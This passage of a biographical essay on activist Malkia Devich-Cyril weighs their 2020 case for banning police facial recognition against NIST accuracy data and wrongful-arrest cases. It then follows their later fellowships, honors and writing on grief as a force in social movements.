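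The ACLU's case page has no update after June 2020 and lists no ruling or settlement. The lawsuit revealed the scale of the FBI's records, but the end of the label can't be credited to the lawsuit alone, because the Congressional Black Caucus and some police leaders had also opposed the label.

### "Facial recognition … must go"

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business. Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the software to local police for the time being. Devich-Cyril, by then a senior fellow at MediaJustice, responded in The Atlantic with *Defund Facial Recognition* (2020). They wrote that half of American adults were already in police face databases and that one department in four could search them. Clearview AI had copied about three billion photos from social media and other websites, and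 its customers included the Minneapolis police. Activists had long demanded that cities cut police budgets, and Devich-Cyril wanted cities to give up the surveillance technology too. They concluded that facial recognition "must go" rather than get more oversight or better software.

Devich-Cyril traced facial recognition to racist theories that a person's character could be read from the shape of their head. The comparison fits software meant to detect emotion or criminality, which Devich-Cyril also discussed, better than software that checks whether two photos show the same person, because identifying someone involves no judgment about character. They also criticized IBM for continuing to sell AI for predictive policing. A search found no broader remarks by Devich-Cyril on AI since 2023.

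### The figure of 100 times

In *Defund Facial Recognition*, Devich-Cyril cited a study as showing that the software misidentified Black and Asian American people up to 100 times as often as white men. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the study cited, tested 189 algorithms for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people.

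The figure is genuine, but it covers only false positives in one-to-one matching, the kind of check a phone makes before unlocking. In NIST's summary, false positives, or matches between photos of two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. False negatives, or failures to match two photos of the same person, usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and in American mugshots Black and white faces had the lowest rates.

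Police looking for an unknown suspect run a one-to-many search, which compares a face with a whole database. NIST found more false positives for Black women in these searches, but some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap. In many investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 closest faces, even when the suspect is not in the database. Grother and colleagues wrote that the algorithm's racial gap in false positives does not matter in these cases, because the outcome depends on how a human reviewer treats the list, and that human reviewers often perform poorly.

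The newest tests still show large gaps for some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from one-to-many searches in which the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The test database held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to mismatch East Asian women. The database held far fewer West African women, so the 19-fold gap probably understates the software's difficulty with their faces.

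The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes the industry's case that a large ratio between two tiny error rates can mislead. On American mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group. One algorithm's rate for Black men was 0.025 percent, or one false match in 4,000 comparisons. That rate is negligible for unlocking a phone but not for searching a database of millions.

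NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that an algorithm's racial gap grows in one-to-many searches when both the database and the searches include many people from the affected group. Police have arrested Black Americans at disproportionate rates, so mugshot databases contain a disproportionate number of them. Devich-Cyril's general claim that technology extends existing power is therefore better supported than the statistic they cited for it.

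### The case for regulated use

Defenders of police facial recognition can point to cases it helped solve. In 2018 police in Maryland used it to identify the man who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper, after he refused to give his name. Without the software, detectives rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. The software has also quickly become more accurate. In NIST's tests, the best software failed to find the right mugshot in about 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in the latest round. But blurry images from security cameras are harder to match than mugshots.

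Under the rules that these defenders propose, a match is only a lead. A trained person reviews it, and detectives need independent evidence before an arrest. Legislators can also limit searches to serious crimes and require a warrant to search driver's license photos. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, the 2016 Georgetown report that Devich-Cyril cited for the size of police databases, also proposed such rules. Detroit adopted some of them in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man whom its police had arrested in front of his young daughters and held for almost 30 hours because of a false match. The city's police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result.

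The wrongful arrests show both why such rules are needed and how easily police ignore them. By June 2026, police had made more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. That number is small compared with the many searches police run, but it is a minimum because defendants often never learn that police used the software. The first six people known to have been wrongly arrested were all Black.

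Disputed arrests involving facial recognition have continued. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that a woman who spent six months in jail had filed a lawsuit alleging that North Dakota police treated a false match as sufficient grounds for arrest. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blamed police in Jacksonville, Florida, for treating candidate matches as probable cause rather than leads.

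In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on a facial recognition match. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented an allegedly fraudulent check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the police department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not protect him. But the judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, and the risk of personal liability may make other officers more careful.

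### Errors or use

Better software and stricter review would answer only part of Devich-Cyril's objection. A system that never made a mistake would be better at finding people who had attended a protest. Selinger and Hartzog (2020) argued in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* that accurate systems might be more dangerous, because officials would want to use them more often and people would stay away from protests and places of worship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also holds that the technology is too dangerous for police whether or not it is fully accurate, as Guariglia (2025) wrote in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

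Devich-Cyril cited Baltimore in 2015, where police used facial recognition on people protesting Freddie Gray's death in police custody. Geofeedia, a surveillance company, claimed in its marketing that police had run protesters' social media photos through the software and arrested those with outstanding warrants. The company had reason to exaggerate its usefulness, but the case still illustrates the problem, because even if the arrests were lawful, making them required police to check the faces of people they had no reason to suspect.

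A law could forbid that kind of search and still let detectives identify a murder suspect from a photograph. Devich-Cyril would not trust police to obey it, and the history of COINTELPRO is a good reason for that distrust. A ban is also easier to enforce, because any search would violate it. But it would keep police from using the software to solve serious crimes, a drawback Devich-Cyril did not weigh in the 2020 essay. The evidence justifies a ban on scanning crowds and protests more clearly than a ban on every search.

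### Moratoriums and company pledges

Devich-Cyril preferred permanent bans on facial recognition but considered government moratoriums useful "on the road to its abolition". They had little faith in pauses by companies. According to Selinger and Hartzog's list, 13 cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned government use of facial recognition by August 2020. Minneapolis and New Orleans soon adopted restrictions.

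Some of these gains did not last. In 2022, New Orleans loosened its ban and Virginia replaced a near-ban with rules for police use. California's moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking other agencies to run searches. The federal moratorium bill that Devich-Cyril supported failed in 2020, as did new versions introduced in 2021 and 2023. These reversals support Devich-Cyril's preference for permanent bans over moratoriums, but they also show that a later council can weaken a ban meant to be permanent.

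Devich-Cyril noted that Microsoft had promised to stop selling facial recognition software to local police, though it had never sold them any. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon had ruled out sales to federal agencies, and Microsoft had pitched its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017. Devich-Cyril gave IBM more credit for leaving the business entirely.

The pledges did not turn out as this ranking would suggest. Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. But in 2023 IBM signed a contract to develop a biometrics system for the British government that was to include face matching for police. American police could still buy from companies that had made no such pledge. Clearview's database grew from three billion images to more than 50 billion by 2024. In 2025 the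 news site 404 Media reported that US immigration agents were using a phone app to identify people by pointing a camera at their faces.

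## After the directorship: fellowships, honors and writing on grief

Devich-Cyril stepped down as executive director of MediaJustice on December 31, 2019, and became its first senior fellow. Sage Crump, who chaired the board, wrote that a committee of board and staff members had spent the previous year on the handover. Steven Renderos, who had worked at MediaJustice for nine years, became the new director. The board hoped that the fellowship would free Devich-Cyril to expand the wider media justice movement while a new generation took over the organization. In July 2020, Devich-Cyril called for an end to police facial recognition.

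Renderos grew up in an immigrant household in Los Angeles during the campaign for Proposition 187, a 1994 ballot measure to deny public services to undocumented immigrants. He later ran the media justice program at Main Street Project, the network's anchor in Minneapolis, and then directed MediaJustice's campaigns. In early 2020 MediaJustice acknowledged that it was moving on from being "explicitly Black and queer led", though its leadership team was entirely people of color. Revenue more than doubled within two years of the change of director, probably in part because donors gave heavily to racial justice groups after the killing of George Floyd.

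Devich-Cyril's wife, Alana, died of cancer in 2018, which gave them a personal reason to leave the directorship. In a December 2024 interview, Convergence's *Holding Our Collective Grief, w/ Sarah Jaffe and Malkia Devich-Cyril*, they said that after her death they did not want to continue what they had been doing.

### Honors and fellowships

Devich-Cyril received most of their honors while still a director, for work on media and technology policy.

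| Year | Honor | Giver | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Donald H. McGannon Award | United Church of Christ's media office | Advancing women and people of color in media reform |
| 2013 | Prime Movers fellowship | Hunt Alternatives | None in the biographies |
| 2015 | Hugh M. Hefner First Amendment Award | Hugh M. Hefner Foundation | Driving the net neutrality movement and framing the issue as media justice |
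| 2016 | Pioneer Award | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Linking net neutrality to racial justice, and work on surveillance and prisoners' rights |
| 2017 | The Root 100 | The Root, a Black news site | None in the biographies |

The 2012, 2013 and 2017 dates come from a Columbia University biography, which also lists a 2020 honor from Good Morning America. The McGannon Award is linked to Devich-Cyril's early campaigns because the church office behind the award had also brought the case against the Mississippi station WLBT.

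The Hefner Foundation called Devich-Cyril "the driving force in the net neutrality movement", according to MediaJustice. NewsDakota confirms the foundation's award to Devich-Cyril, which New York Times reporter James Risen also received that year. In their acceptance speech, published as Center for Media Justice's *Hugh Hefner speech* (2015), Devich-Cyril more modestly and accurately credited a national coalition of internet companies, policy experts and technologists that was "far greater than us".

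EFF announced Devich-Cyril's 2016 award alongside one for Max Schrems, an Austrian data protection activist. According to Stanford CIS's *Honoring Visionaries at the 25th Annual Pioneer Awards*, EFF's legal director praised Devich-Cyril for being as dedicated to helping others speak as to speaking. Devich-Cyril used the occasion to call for dismantling gang databases and predictive policing and for "abolishing the surveillance state". So their shift from democratic control of police technology toward abolition had begun by September 2016, nearly four years before the Atlantic essay.

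While directing CMJ, Devich-Cyril was also a nonresidential fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, focusing on electronic surveillance. Most of the later fellowships supported their writing on grief. The Rosenberg Foundation, a California funder, made them a Leading Edge fellow from 2022 to 2024, and they wrote at Mesa Refuge, a writers' retreat north of San Francisco, in 2023. A biography at Inquest, a magazine about ending mass incarceration, also lists a senior fellowship at the Philanthropic Initiative for Racial Equity and a residency at Narrative Initiative, which trains activists in storytelling.

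According to Mesa Refuge, Devich-Cyril also appears in the documentaries *Outfoxed* (2004), about Fox News; *Miss Representation* (2011), about the portrayal of women; and *13th* (2016), Ava DuVernay's Oscar-nominated film about mass incarceration. They wrote the afterword to *We Will Not Cancel Us* (2020), in which the writer adrienne maree brown urges activists to repair harm within their movements instead of publicly shaming one another. They increasingly spoke about grief, on podcasts such as Refuge in Grief's *Organized Grief = Social Movements with Malkia Devich-Cyril*, recorded in 2023.

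### Unequal loss

Devich-Cyril later argued that Black Americans lose relatives earlier and more often than white Americans because of conditions that politics can change. In a 2021 essay for The Nation, *Loss Runs Like a River Through My Life*, they supported this with research on bereavement. A Black child was three times as likely as a white child to lose a mother by age 10, and twice as likely to lose a father. By 60, Black people were 90 percent more likely to have lost at least four family members.

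Devich-Cyril drew on the sociologist Debra Umberson, who concluded that exposure to death contributes to lifelong racial inequality. This makes bereavement a cause of disadvantage as well as a result of it. A child who loses a parent may also lose an income and a home, and prolonged grief can damage a survivor's health. Devich-Cyril concluded that healing would require justice, including reparations, as well as comfort.

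This is the best-supported part of the argument, although Devich-Cyril sometimes stated the numbers loosely. In their Rosenberg Foundation profile, they said that Black people suffered 74,000 more deaths a year than white people from 2016 to 2018. That is impossible as worded, because the white population is far larger and has many more deaths each year. The figure must refer to how many more Black people died than would have died at white death rates. The essay's statement that Black people were up to four times as likely to die of Covid describes the early pandemic, and the gap later narrowed.

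The essay also connects grief to Devich-Cyril's earlier career. On the third Sunday of March 2020, they held the first online meeting of what became Pandemic Joy, a group that sang, meditated and mourned together. Devich-Cyril wrote that they had found company in loss through the internet they had "spent decades fighting for". They also noted that Black users faced harassment and that a third of Black and Latino Americans had no computer access at home. Their claim that the internet turned hidden bereavement into a visible public health crisis is harder to support, since newspapers and television also covered the deaths heavily.

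### From grief to "radical grievance"

Devich-Cyril thought mourning could lead to political change. In the Emergent Strategy Podcast episode *Radical Grievance with Malkia Devich Cyril*, from about 2022, they said organizers should direct grief toward "radical grievance", which could become "transformative governance". In this process, people who think of a death as private misfortune first recognize it as part of a pattern, then demand that those responsible answer for it, and finally gain enough power to change the institutions that caused it.

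Devich-Cyril's example was Mamie Till-Mobley, whose 14-year-old son, Emmett, was lynched in Mississippi in 1955. Till-Mobley left his coffin open at the funeral because, Devich-Cyril said, she understood his death as part of a pattern of killing. Devich-Cyril saw a recent model in Marked by COVID, which organizes people who lost relatives to the pandemic. Kristin Urquiza founded the group after the disease killed her father, who had believed his governor's assurances that it was safe to go out.

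Devich-Cyril also argued that grief could move people to the right. They told the podcast that right-wing politicians turned it into resentment, drawing on real economic losses and on white people's sense that they were losing status. Devich-Cyril's example in Narrative Initiative's *Wielding Grief to Enact Change* (2022) was the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants. In 2024 they told Convergence that Donald Trump's MAGA movement was "straight up a maladaptation to loss".

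The examples show that grief can start a movement, but Devich-Cyril chose cases in which it did. Most families who lose someone to violence or neglect never organize, and Devich-Cyril acknowledged that sorrow often makes people less active. They argued that organizers must therefore offer the bereaved somewhere to belong. That is plausible, but they did not compare people who received such support with people who did not.

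A Trump supporter whose town lost its factory could also dispute the claim that describes MAGA as a failure to mourn. He could say that he did what Devich-Cyril recommends, by turning his loss into a grievance and using the grievance to help elect a government. Devich-Cyril would object that his movement blames people with less power and breaks up solidarity. This is a serious moral objection, but it depends on Devich-Cyril's views about justice and would apply whether or not his politics came from grief. Calling MAGA a failure to mourn also makes it easy to ignore the reasons supporters give for backing the movement.

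### Grief inside organizations

The advice for activist groups is more practical and draws on Devich-Cyril's own failings as a director. In *Grief Belongs in Social Movements. Can We Embrace It?*, an excerpt from brown's 2021 book *Holding Change* published in *In These Times*, they wrote that after their mother's death in 2005 they worked through the night and tried to make a family of their coworkers. They won campaigns, but at times led in ways that "didn't center the dignity in myself and others".

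The essay adapts four steps from Cheryl Espinosa-Jones, a grief counselor: feel the loss, seek comfort, find inspiration, then act. Nobody can skip a step, so an organization that sends grieving employees straight back to work is asking them to act before they are ready. Devich-Cyril recommended longer bereavement leave, money for counseling, and training employees to do one another's jobs. They also told managers to stop praising people who return to work immediately.

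These measures would be worthwhile even if grief had no special political power. They would also strain a small organization. MediaJustice had a staff of 14 in early 2020, so one long absence could stall a campaign unless someone else knew the work.

Devich-Cyril also proposed policy changes, telling Narrative Initiative that cities should have bereavement offices, that the country needed new federal bereavement policies, and that prisons should change their rules on attending funerals. Devich-Cyril said they did not have "the clearest answer" on policy and that cultural change mattered too.

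### When grief and organizing become the same thing

In The Fascism Barometer's *Grief Is the Healing* (2025), Devich-Cyril set out a longer version of the steps. People first acknowledge what they have lost, let themselves feel it, and receive support from others. They then find meaning in the loss and become leaders who can help other grieving people. Finally, they act together to change the conditions that caused the loss.

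Devich-Cyril told a story from their youth to explain why leaders should pass on what they have gained. When they were about 14 and had just published a small book of poems, their mother sent them out with a shopping cart to sell copies for a dollar each. They came home with about $100 and plans to buy sneakers, and she asked which charity they wanted to give the money to.

In 2022 Devich-Cyril defined grief as any response to loss and said it could make people either more radical or more reactionary. In 2025 they defined it differently, saying that grief was "always the healing" and that "grief and organizing are the same thing." They attributed isolation and despair to "alienation", and described reactionary grief as grief that people had ignored or distorted.

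The broader definition has some support from psychology. YES! Magazine's *Endings* describes a 2022 study in which Da'Mere Wilson and Mary-Frances O'Connor argued that limiting grief to the death of a loved one was "too narrow in scope" for understanding Black Americans' experience. But the later definition makes the political claim nearly impossible to disprove. If grief includes the move to collective action, then grief leads to action by definition, and anyone who does not act has not properly grieved. Under the earlier definition, researchers could test whether mourning helps people organize.

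In Becoming the People's *Grief is the Medicine with Malkia Devich Cyril* (2024), Devich-Cyril said they were still researching the steps and did not want to present anything as definitive, and they told Convergence that there was not enough research. The interviewers did little to test Devich-Cyril's ideas, and some were former colleagues. Prentis Hemphill, the host of Becoming the People, once worked for them at MediaJustice, and Ejeris Dixon of The Fascism Barometer had worked with them on warning communities of color about fascism.

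Some mourners may not want to be organized. Devich-Cyril said that ordinary grief groups, which must welcome everyone, discouraged them from discussing police killings or Gaza alongside their own losses. Separate groups let activists have those discussions without requiring every bereaved person to treat a death as political.

### Radical Loss, the book and present work

Such groups became part of Radical Loss, Devich-Cyril's project on grief in social movements. For the Rosenberg fellowship, Devich-Cyril planned research and advocacy in schools, prisons and activist organizations, and possibly public memorials in the Bay Area. By 2025 they had worked with educators and students in the Butte school system and built an online library about loss and movements. They also ran the Freedom Cleanse, in which 50 to 60 people met online each month and committed to giving up, for ten days, something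 that stood in the way of their freedom. Radical Loss announced in a recruitment form that its online grief groups would restart in January 2026 with new volunteer facilitators.

A biography at The Forge, a magazine for organizers, lists what appear to be Devich-Cyril's current roles: founder of the Radical Loss Initiative and co-director of healing, sustainability and culture strategy at the Movement Innovation Collaborative. According to InfluenceWatch's *Movement Innovation Collaborative*, the collaborative is an Oakland-based coalition of California advocacy groups, founded in 2024 with $85 million from the California Endowment, a health foundation. The biography mentions MediaJustice only as an organization Devich-Cyril used to lead, so the senior fellowship has probably ended. In 2024 they also sat on the boards of ReFrame, which trains activists in communications, and Next River, which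 the writer Mia Birdsong runs.

The book has been in progress since at least 2022, when Devich-Cyril joined Narrative Initiative's yearlong coaching program for activist authors. It was then called *Radical Loss: Black Grief Can Change the World*, and Devich-Cyril planned to combine memoir with political essays and interviews. They also wanted to examine reactionary grief among white people as closely as radical grief. By the time of the Mesa Refuge residency, the title was *There Will Be Living After All*, with a subtitle about Black grief in the present century. Devich-Cyril gave nearly the same title to a 2023 essay for YES! Magazine, *There Will Be Living, After All*, which begins with nights spent watching videos of children killed in Gaza. When Hemphill asked in July 2024 when the book would appear, Devich-Cyril said they were asking themselves the same question. The Forge's biography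 does not list the book.
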